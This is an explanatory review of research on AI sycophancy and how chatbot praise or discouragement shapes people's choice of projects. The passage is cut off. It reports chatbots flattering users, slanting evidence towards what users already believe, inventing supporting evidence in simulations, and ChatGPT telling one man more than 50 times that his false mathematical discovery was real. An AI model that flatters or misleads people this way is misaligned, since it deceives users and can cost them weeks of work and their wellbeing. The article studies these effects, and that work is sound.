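# How AI enthusiasm and discouragement affect which ideas people pursue

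## What an AI's enthusiasm or discouragement is, and how it could change a choice

People choosing a research question, business plan or creative project now often describe it to an AI chatbot before they commit. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a conversation, and its reply usually mixes praise, doubt and advice. Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, cite a survey in which 47% of people who started businesses in 2024 used generative AI for some purpose, more than double the previous year's share.

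Suppose an agricultural engineer has time either to build a cheap microphone that detects insects in stored grain or to study old harvest records that nobody has digitised. She describes both ideas to a chatbot. It calls the microphone exciting and timely and offers a plan for the first month. It calls the records study reasonable, then lists ways it could disappoint. She builds the microphone. She might have done so anyway. Or she may have learned something about the market from the reply, felt more capable of the work, or stopped thinking about the records study once the conversation moved on.

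### Tone, verdict and reasons

The engineer received an evaluative tone, a verdict and supporting reasons together. The tone is how warm or cold the model's wording about an idea is. The verdict is its stated judgement of the idea's worth, such as a score, a ranking or advice to go ahead. The reasons are the facts and arguments in the reply, for instance that grain stores already buy a rival device. A reply can easily recommend a project in a dry tone or advise against it in a gushing one. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that they told Google's Gemini 3 Pro they wanted to write about sycophantic AI and belief, and it called this a "strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". That phrase has a warm tone and a favourable verdict but gives no reasons. "Enthusiasm" and "discouragement" describe output of this kind, without assuming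 that the model has feelings.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or to agree with them more than the evidence supports. A group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy divides it along similar lines. LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy* that numerical sycophancy moves the content of an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, while verbal sycophancy is expressed through flattery, reassurance and tone. Suppose the engineer believes her microphone has a 30% chance of success, but the evidence available to the model supports 10%. A reply of 25% would be numerical sycophancy. A reply of 10% that also told her only a rare mind could have thought of the idea would be verbal sycophancy. The MIT group is running an experiment that adjusts both kinds in an AI's answers and measures how far people's opinions shift.

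There is evidence that models represent flattery and agreement with false claims separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity on examples with and without each behaviour, calculated the average difference, and added that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. Adding the "praise" difference produced more flattery but hardly changed how often the model agreed with false claims. Adding the "false agreement" difference had the reverse effect. The tests used arithmetic and simple facts, which are very different from business plans, but the result suggests that a developer could train away false agreement and leave the flattery in place.

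*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) counts only praise that exceeds what the quality of a contribution and the person's expected ability warrant. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 overpraised in 15.1% of replies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry. An untried project, like a moral question, has no answer key, so the higher figure may be a better guide to how AIs respond to projects, though nobody in the study submitted one. Anthropic reported a lower rate of sycophancy, 9%, in real conversations where people sought personal guidance, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in May 2026. The company used a classifier that checked, among other things, whether praise was proportional to the merit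 of ideas.

### Information, motivation and attention

Expectancy-value theory, a standard psychological account of how people choose what to attempt, helps show where a chatbot's reaction could influence that choice. John Atkinson developed the theory in the 1950s, and Jacquelynne Eccles later extended it to education. It holds that people choose activities and persist at them according to how well they expect to do and how much they value the activity. *International Students' Motivation to Study Abroad* lists the parts of that value as enjoyment, personal importance, usefulness for other goals, and cost, which counts against the other three.

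An AI's reply can influence the engineer's choice through information, by changing her estimate of the idea's chance of success. A reply that names a competitor or a cheaper component gives her grounds to revise that estimate. Praise can too, if she treats it as evidence, but how much weight it deserves depends on how readily the model gives it. Suppose she starts at 5% and the model praises 90% of the ideas that would succeed. If it also praises 80% of those that would fail, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) raises her estimate only to 5.6%. If she assumes that it praises just 40% of the failures, the same praise raises her estimate to 10.6%. How much people actually discount praise is an empirical question.

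The motivation route changes effort and persistence through self-efficacy, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. According to the summary of his theory in *Academic self-efficacy*, people with low self-efficacy for a task may avoid it, while those who feel capable try harder and persist longer when it becomes difficult. The belief comes from a person's own past performance, the example of others, persuasion, and bodily and emotional states. A chatbot's encouragement is a form of persuasion, but past performance is the strongest source, so a compliment should count for less with an engineer who has already built three sensors than with one who has built none.

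Bandura also separated this belief from outcome expectancy, which *The Educational Situation Quality Model* describes as the belief that one's effort will lead to the desired result. The engineer might be sure she can build the microphone but doubt that any farmer will buy it, in which case telling her "You can do this" would not address her doubt.

Better information corrects an estimate without changing the project, but encouragement that keeps someone working for another six months may raise the real chance of success, making an overgenerous forecast partly self-fulfilling. Lu and colleagues review studies in which entrepreneurs who use generative AI have higher self-efficacy, which in turn predicts stronger intentions to start a business. These are associations, and confident people may be quicker to adopt new tools. Lu and colleagues also warn that AI use can inflate confidence beyond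 ability.

Attention affects a choice in another way, by determining which options the person compares. *The motivational system of task values and anticipated emotions* points out that in expectancy-value theory, people judge a task's value relative to that of other tasks. The theory also counts the valued alternatives an activity displaces against that activity. A chatbot that answers an idea with a month-by-month plan keeps the conversation on that idea. The user's wording can have the same effect, even without flattery from the chatbot. Lu and colleagues imagine a founder who asks why a sleep app for students will succeed and receives reasons for success because that is what the founder requested.

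### A decision near the threshold

A pursuit decision is the choice to start, continue, change or drop a project. Suppose the microphone is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and trying costs 8. At a 5% chance of success, the expected value (the chance multiplied by the worth) is 5, which is less than the cost, so the engineer should not start. At 10%, the expected value is 10, so she should. A shift from 5% to 10% reverses her decision, but a shift from 40% to 45% would not, because both of those chances are above her break-even point of 8%.

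The compliment discussed above leads her to build only if she reads it as selective, which raises her estimate to 10.6%. If she reads it as near-universal courtesy, her estimate stays at 5.6% and she does not build. Discouragement can lower someone's estimate back below the level at which they would build.

The same numbers can illustrate the other routes. If encouragement makes her work harder and raises the true chance of success from 5% to 9%, a bad project becomes worthwhile, unless the extra work also pushes the cost above 9. If the records study would bring her an expected gain of 4 after costs, the microphone has to beat that gain, which raises its break-even point from 8% to 12%. At a 10% chance, she should build the microphone if it is her only idea, but not if she still remembers the records study.

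Mistakes close to the threshold do little harm to the person who makes them. Starting a project with a true chance of 5% loses 3 on average, and giving up on one with a true chance of 10% forgoes an average gain of 2. The losses grow when a reply changes someone's estimate a lot, or when it moves many people in the same direction. Few people do this arithmetic, and hardly anyone could say whether an original project has a 5% or a 10% chance, so a chatbot's reaction could decide whether they pursue it.

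### Why models lean towards agreement

Much of the agreeable tone probably comes from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it towards replies that people want, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If raters tend to favor agreement, the reward model can learn to score agreeable replies higher.

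Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset and found that raters tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views. This match was consistently among the best predictors of the rater's choice, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. The researchers also asked five assistants of the time to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

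Training can amplify a model's tendency to agree with users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistaken claim half the time, and every endorsement scores one unit above every correction. At unit training strength, the odds of endorsement are multiplied by about 2.7, which raises the rate from 50% to 73%. A model that starts at 2% ends near 5%. The rate rises most when the model was already fairly likely to give either reply. The merit of an untried idea looks like a question of that sort, though the paper's experiments used factual questions. When the researchers scored replies with publicly available reward models, endorsing the user's error scored higher than correcting it on roughly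 30–40% of prompts and lower on the majority.

More recent work at Meta suggests that human raters' preferences are less to blame for chatbots' excessive agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the agreement was often warranted. For unverifiable claims about users' own actions and work, the category nearest to a project idea, raters favoured agreement by about 8 points in two datasets and slightly disfavoured it in the third. Separately, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. A chatbot that remembers its user may therefore be less critical of that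 user's ideas.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to change the tone. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports research in which users preferred the sycophantic models even as those models left them more convinced that they were right. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, derive another incentive, which requires no reward for agreement. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, a company that wants its model to look reliable does best to pull some answers towards what users already think. If users check every answer equally often, the same mathematics favours exaggeration. This result is theoretical and does not show that any company reasons this way.

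The best-documented failure was an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. LaMontagne recalls that the model would take the side of a user who asked about a risky business idea. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

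The second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained the cause. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. Automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched because of the users' approval, which turned out to be a misleading measure of quality. Neither statement establishes how many people, if any, pursued a business idea because of that week's replies.

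### Four views of the effect

One view is that AI praise draws people into weak ideas. Batista and Griffiths argue that a model that keeps offering evidence in line with a person's hypothesis makes them surer of it without bringing them closer to the truth. The opposing view is that people discount the praise and use the information. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice flattered people but on average moved them away from the options they had initially favoured.

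Others think that encouragement helps and discouragement does more harm, because people often abandon promising projects out of doubt before anyone has tested them. Some think tone is a distraction, because models favour the same kinds of ideas, and a community that consults them will concentrate on those ideas however politely or coldly the models respond.

The disagreement depends on factual questions that research can at least partly answer. The most basic is whether encouragement or discouragement changes what people pursue, or only how they feel about it. No known experiment has randomly varied a model's tone towards people's own projects and then tracked what they did, so every view relies on inference from related evidence. Much also depends on whether language models can tell good ideas from bad ones, since a discouraging verdict can save people years of work on a bad idea, but can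 also make them abandon a good one if the model judges poorly. It also matters whether shared advice narrows a community's collective exploration, the spread of effort over different ideas, including unpopular ones. Another question is whether AI feedback improves or weakens individuals' own judgement of ideas, including what scientists call research taste, the skill of choosing problems worth pursuing before any results are in.

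## The view that AI praise draws people into weak ideas

People who worry about AI praise worry mostly about its effect on people with bad ideas. A chatbot's encouragement changes little for someone with a good idea, who could have found support elsewhere. But a chatbot that only ever agrees can keep someone with a bad idea from running into the contrary evidence that would normally make them stop. Batista and Griffiths make this argument most precisely. In their analysis, the user draws the right conclusions from the evidence she receives, and her only mistake is about where that evidence comes from.

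### Evidence made to fit the idea

Suppose the agricultural engineer thinks there is a 0.30 probability that her insect microphone has a healthy market. She asks a chatbot for examples of how grain stores responded to similar devices. If 80% of stores would buy one in a healthy market and 40% would in a poor market, an example of a store that bought one should raise her belief. The probability that the market is healthy and she hears about a buyer is 0.30 × 0.8, or 0.24. Her total probability of hearing about a buyer is 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.4, or 0.52. By Bayes' rule, her new belief is 0.24 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.46. An example of a store that refused would lower it to 0.06 ÷ 0.48, or 0.125.

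An unbiased chatbot chooses its examples regardless of what she thinks. If the market is poor, it mentions a buyer 40% of the time, and her belief averages 0.26 after one example. If the market is healthy, her belief averages 0.39. In both cases her belief moves towards the truth on average, and more examples move it closer.

The sycophantic chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's own guess were right. The analysis assumes that she voices each guess in proportion to how strongly she believes it. So 30% of the time she says the market is healthy and hears about a buyer with probability 0.8, and 70% of the time she says it is poor and hears about a buyer with probability 0.4. This means she hears about a buyer 52% of the time. Her belief that the market is healthy rises to 0.46 when she does and falls to 0.125 when she doesn't, so it averages 0.52 × 0.46 + 0.48 × 0.125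 = 0.30, which is where it started, whatever the state of the real market.

The general proof works the same way. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) the probability of an example d if h is true. Bayes' rule multiplies p(h) by p(d|h) and divides by the user's overall probability of seeing d. The sycophantic chatbot produces d with that same overall probability, because it chooses hypotheses in proportion to the user's belief in them. Averaging the new belief over all possible examples weights each one by this probability, which cancels the division. Since the values of p(d|h) sum to 1 across all examples, the average new belief is p(h).

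Individual users' beliefs do not stay at 0.30, though, and most people pitch one idea and stick with it rather than voice a fresh guess in every message. If the engineer says that the market is healthy and the chatbot draws ten examples from that hypothesis, about eight will be buyers, and her belief will rise to 0.92. After twenty examples in the same proportion, it will be above 0.99. She would become just as sure that the market was healthy if it were actually poor, whereas ten unbiased examples from a poor market, with four buyers among them, would have taken her belief below 0.01. Among 100 people who start where she did, about 30 say the market is healthy, about 70 say it is poor, and each group becomes nearly certain of what it said. The average belief is still 0.30, although hardly anyone now holds it.

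Batista and Griffiths stop at beliefs, but the same numbers carry over to a pursuit decision. Suppose the engineer will build the microphone if her belief exceeds 0.40. Ten unbiased examples take her past that point 88% of the time if the market is healthy and only 5% of the time if it is poor. Ten examples drawn from her own confident pitch take her past it 88% of the time in both cases. For a good idea, the sycophantic chatbot's examples look just like honest ones, so among people who pitch with confidence, every project it adds is a bad one. (It would also confirm a doubter's doubts about a good idea, since it agrees with those too.)

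The argument depends on the user mistaking the examples for independent evidence. An engineer who knew that the chatbot had built them from her own pitch would learn nothing from them and stay at 0.30. The argument also depends on chatbots choosing examples this way, which Batista and Griffiths set out to test.

### The rule-discovery experiment

The researchers recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the sequence also suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The researchers gave the model different instructions for five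 groups.

| Version of the AI | How it chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess while obeying the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction on sequences, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the participant's guess and the true rule | 8.4% |
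| Default | No instruction beyond running the task | 5.9% |

Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12 from the confirming version and 2-8-14 from the disconfirming one. People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those using the ordinary chatbot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be due to chance.

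Warmth does not explain the pattern. The agreeable version had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, yet its users found the rule twice as often as the default version's users. With about 100 people in each group, that means roughly twelve people found it against six, so the agreeable version may have been no better, but nothing suggests it was worse. The sequences people saw seem to have mattered more than how pleasantly the model presented them. The disconfirming version helped only half as much as random sequences did, perhaps because it too chose its sequences in reaction to the participant's guess.

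Confidence changed as the analysis predicts. From the first round to the third, it rose by 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 with the default, and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming version and 56.8 with random sequences. People who used the confirming version and never found the rule still gained 10.5 points. The random group's drop shows how discouraging unbiased evidence can be. Seven in ten of that group never found the right rule, though they had lost confidence in a wrong one or at least had reason to.

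In the random group, 16.1% of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Uneven dropout can distort a comparison because the people who stay may be the ones who are doing well. But it probably explains little of the difference in discovery here. If the missing 16% of the random group had stayed and all failed, the group's discovery rate would have fallen from 29.5% to about 25%. Dropping out is also the closest thing in the experiment to abandoning a project, though quitting a five-minute task that pays $1.10 is a poor proxy for giving up a business.

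In this puzzle, the AI was the only source of new evidence, whereas people doing Wason's original task could propose their own sequences and learn whether they obeyed the rule. Most projects also offer evidence from outside the AI. The engineer, for example, can telephone a grain store. Batista and Griffiths also acknowledge that the default model may confirm guesses because it treats a stated hypothesis as a request for examples, not because it is flattering the user. This would still mislead the user, but training the model to flatter less might not fix the problem.

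### Political opinions and personal conflicts

Two larger sets of experiments used topics that people care about more than number sequences. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about politics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. The first experiment had 1,083 American participants. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was instructed to validate their views, instructed to question them, or given no instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

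The shifts in the first experiment were small. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's positions 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control group's and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made positions 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, which the researchers had not expected. Changes of this size would reverse a decision only for someone who was already close to deciding the other way. But people have usually held their views on gun control for years, and their opinion of a new idea may be easier to shift.

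The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of validation and facts. Some chatbots agreed or disagreed with people and gave facts to support their side, while others agreed or disagreed without giving any. People who talked to a validating chatbot ended up more extreme than those who talked to a questioning one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed opinions. This fits the number puzzle well, and it suggests that a chatbot that lists reasons the microphone will sell and leaves out the reason it won't is more of a danger to the engineer than one that calls it brilliant.

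Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time on posts to a Reddit forum where people had asked whether they behaved badly and the community had decided that they had.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Endorsement raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.07, 1.55 and 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.34,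 1.04 and 0.49 points. The effects were smallest in the experiment on real conflicts, which is the closest to ordinary use. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

One of these experiments came close to testing the effects of evaluative tone and verdict separately. The researchers varied the style of the replies shown to 804 participants, making them either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, independently of whether the replies endorsed the behaviour. Style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, but endorsement had a large effect on both. This suggests that making a chatbot's wording cooler without changing its verdicts would have little effect, at least in conversations about quarrels.

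Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read supposedly neutral replies as mild approval. The differences they found could therefore come from the effect of praise or of criticism. A later study by an overlapping team, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that criticism accounted for some of the difference. The team assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. They used a second AI pass to strip affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, users were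 no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict after a single conversation with the sycophantic version than after one with the neutral version.

Rathje and colleagues found that validating chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence, which matters here because people who think they are more capable may attempt more. After three weeks, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in such self-ratings between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The estimated effect was only 0.06 standard deviations. Both results can be right, since praise may raise people's self-ratings only briefly.

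One finding from the three weeks does support this worry. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with either of the other chatbots. The researchers had chosen topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, so following agreeable advice could do harm. But agreeable advice often matches what people already meant to do, so some of the stronger intention may have been there before the conversation.

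The argument depends on people trusting chatbots that validate them, and participants in both earlier sets of experiments seem to have done so. Those in the political experiments judged the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased, and Cheng's participants often described sycophantic models as fair or objective. But people do not always follow such advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice moved participants away from their initial leanings on average. Neither the political experiments nor those on conflicts measured which projects people pursued, so their findings about political certainty and willingness to apologise may not extend to decisions such as leaving a job to start a company.

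### How long conversations could make it worse

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a person with a project may return to the same conversation for weeks. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled such long conversations mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user spends 100 rounds discussing a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round, she states one answer, choosing it with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence and mentions one. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the new belief affects what she says next.

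Some fraction of the time, the chatbot replies sycophantically, offering whatever evidence best supports the answer the user has just given and inventing it if necessary. The rest of the time, it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. Each piece points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5, so a single piece multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A user who starts at 50% needs 12 more pieces for the false answer than against it to become 99% sure of it, which the researchers count as having spiralled into delusion.

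The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never spiralled with a chatbot that was never sycophantic. Half of them did with one that was always sycophantic, because its replies carried no information about the world and the user's first remarks determined which way she went. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users spiralled than with the chatbot that was never sycophantic. A chatbot that invented evidence at random did less harm at every level, because its replies didn't depend on what the user had said.

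Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the damage in the simulations, but some users still spiralled. Each of the two pieces of evidence it can choose between has a 40% chance of pointing to the false answer, so the chance that at least one does is 1 minus 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can therefore support a user who voices the false answer 64% of the time, whereas an impartial one would do so 40% of the time. As long as she keeps voicing the false answer, she hears more true evidence for it than against it. This matters for project ideas because almost any plan has some true facts in its favour.

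The researchers also made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and let her estimate how sycophantic it was from its replies. Far fewer users spiralled. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50% it fell, because such blatant agreement is easy to notice. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous to this user than one that lied, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

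A perfect reasoner's vulnerability does not quite prove that ordinary people are vulnerable too, though Chandra and colleagues argue that it does. A perfect reasoner responds fully to every piece of evidence, so someone who half-listens to a chatbot, or who has decided never to trust one about money, may be less rational but better protected. The simulated user also has only the chatbot to consult, with no friends, customers or experiments. The model therefore shows that sycophancy can produce false certainty even in a user who reasons perfectly, but its percentages are not estimates of how often this happens. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, have since built a model in which users also have biases and like flattery, and in which opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

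### A false discovery in mathematics

The best-documented case of a person pursuing a worthless idea with a chatbot's encouragement is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* obtained the transcript of his conversations with ChatGPT and published their account in August 2025. According to DT Next's republication of their article, *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, Brooks, who was 47 and had no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He spent 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days.

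Brooks's episode began with a question about pi, after his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about it. Until then, Futurism reports, he had used ChatGPT for things like recipes and financial advice. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it told him that everything was real. Chandra and colleagues note that he came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy but carried on, much as some of their wary simulated users did. When he finally confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real. Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that the episode was "the most traumatic thing in my life". He is now suing OpenAI.

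*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start of the conversation to 6 May 2025, eight days after OpenAI began to withdraw its most flattering update to GPT-4o, so that update cannot have been the whole cause. The length of the conversation may have contributed. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course (Longreads, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, 2025).

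This case shows that a sane adult with a job can put weeks of full-time effort into an empty idea while a chatbot tells him it is real, and that asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may not help. It can't show how often this happens or what Brooks would have done with a more critical chatbot. It also can't show how many people received similar praise and ignored it, because newspapers don't write about them.

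Collecting more cases does not provide a comparison if all of them ended badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 discussed new discoveries in mathematics and physics and then tried to found a church. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The study had no logs from similar users who came to no harm, so it cannot show whether sycophancy was more common in the conversations that went wrong. It also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion.

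Chandra and colleagues cite a larger count of almost 300 cases, gathered by the support organisation the Human Line Project, but it has the same limitation. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers on the chat-log study, told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can set off the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

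Brooks's formula also differs from most weak ideas in how little it was tested outside the conversation. Someone selling a bad microphone soon finds that storekeepers won't buy it, but a supposedly revolutionary theory of mathematics can survive for weeks if its inventor can't check the proofs and only a chatbot reads it. If AI praise does draw people into weak ideas, the effect should be strongest where outside tests are slow, expensive or beyond the person's skill, as they are in much scientific and creative work.

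## The view that people discount the praise and use the information

Batista and Griffiths compared different chatbots, and everyone in their experiment used one. Someone deciding whether to show an idea to a chatbot needs to know how using one compares with deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in March 2026 with just over 1,500 American adults. Their ordinary chatbot mostly gave people arguments for what they already wanted to do, but on average, talking to it moved them away from doing it.

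### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty that other economists had compiled, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks to suit a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill from a table of rates. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. One was a business decision in which participants chose how many gallons of cola to make at $8 each, to sell at $12 each, before they knew the demand.

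After reading a problem, participants pressed one of two buttons to show which option they initially leaned towards. A random draw then gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Everyone went through each condition at least three times. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the sycophantic version differed only in an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat opened with a prepared, editable message describing the problem and the participant's leaning. Chats lasted up to four minutes, and participants then made their final choice.

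The researchers listed 201 arguments relevant to the tasks and had another language model mark which ones the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the user's side. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with the model's marks 79% of the time and with each other's 73% of the time.

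Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the final choices of people who had begun with opposite leanings. Without a chat, the gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations (a unit that puts gallons, dollars and percentages on a common scale). After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, it was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, and the two sides had moved toward each other by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although in most of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed even weak statistical evidence that the gap had widened.

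Some of this convergence may be an artefact. Three tasks offered only two options. If nearly everyone who leans towards an option picks it, a chat that only makes people choose more erratically will narrow the gap. When the researchers used participants' stated certainty instead of their choices in those three tasks, the overall convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations. But erratic choices cannot explain everything, because people also became more accurate on the seven tasks with correct answers, by 0.12 standard deviations. That gain also matters because convergence alone does not show that anyone decided better, since two people who both drift towards an arbitrary number also converge.

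One of the published conversations shows how an agreeable chatbot can still make someone hesitate. A participant leaned towards taking on many counting jobs at 25 cents each. The chatbot estimated that twenty jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5. When the participant suggested treating the work as a game, the chatbot answered "I love that". But when it learned that the participant could not back out later, it advised committing only to a number they were confident of finishing. The participant chose ten of a possible twenty jobs.

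The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user, and 77% of the arguments it raised did. The gap after chatting with this version was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chat, which could easily be chance. The extra sycophancy eliminated the convergence, but it did not drive people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

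Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 experts, mainly economists, psychologists and computer scientists, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap. 82% expected divergence, and only 10% expected as much convergence as the experiment found. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic. Still, their forecasts make it hard to argue afterwards that nobody expected harm in these tasks. About a tenth of the experts thought sycophancy would backfire because blatant agreement would make people think again. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.

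The content of the conversations suggests that information was the main cause of the convergence. Convergence was larger when the chatbot raised a greater share of opposing arguments and when it stated more checkable facts. It was unrelated to how long people chatted, so extra thinking time is an unlikely explanation. Of three measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best and flattery worst. There was no sign that support made people more receptive to criticism, since opposing arguments and facts moved people no more when they came with extra supporting arguments. These are correlations within the ordinary chats, but they don't suggest that people would ignore criticism from a less flattering chatbot.

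### How a user could subtract the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a small mathematical model. The AI shifts its honest estimate towards the user's leaning, and the user, who expects a shift, corrects for it. Suppose two engineers wonder how many of 100 grain stores would buy the insect microphone. The optimist expects 60 and the pessimist 20. The AI's honest estimate is 30, but it slants this by 10 in each user's direction, so it tells the optimist 40 and the pessimist 20. If both expect exactly that slant, the optimist subtracts 10, the pessimist adds 10, and both recover the honest 30. If each then averages 30 with her own first estimate, the optimist ends at 45 and the pessimist at 25.

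| Situation | Optimist's final estimate | Pessimist's final estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Slant of 10, both correct for 10 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
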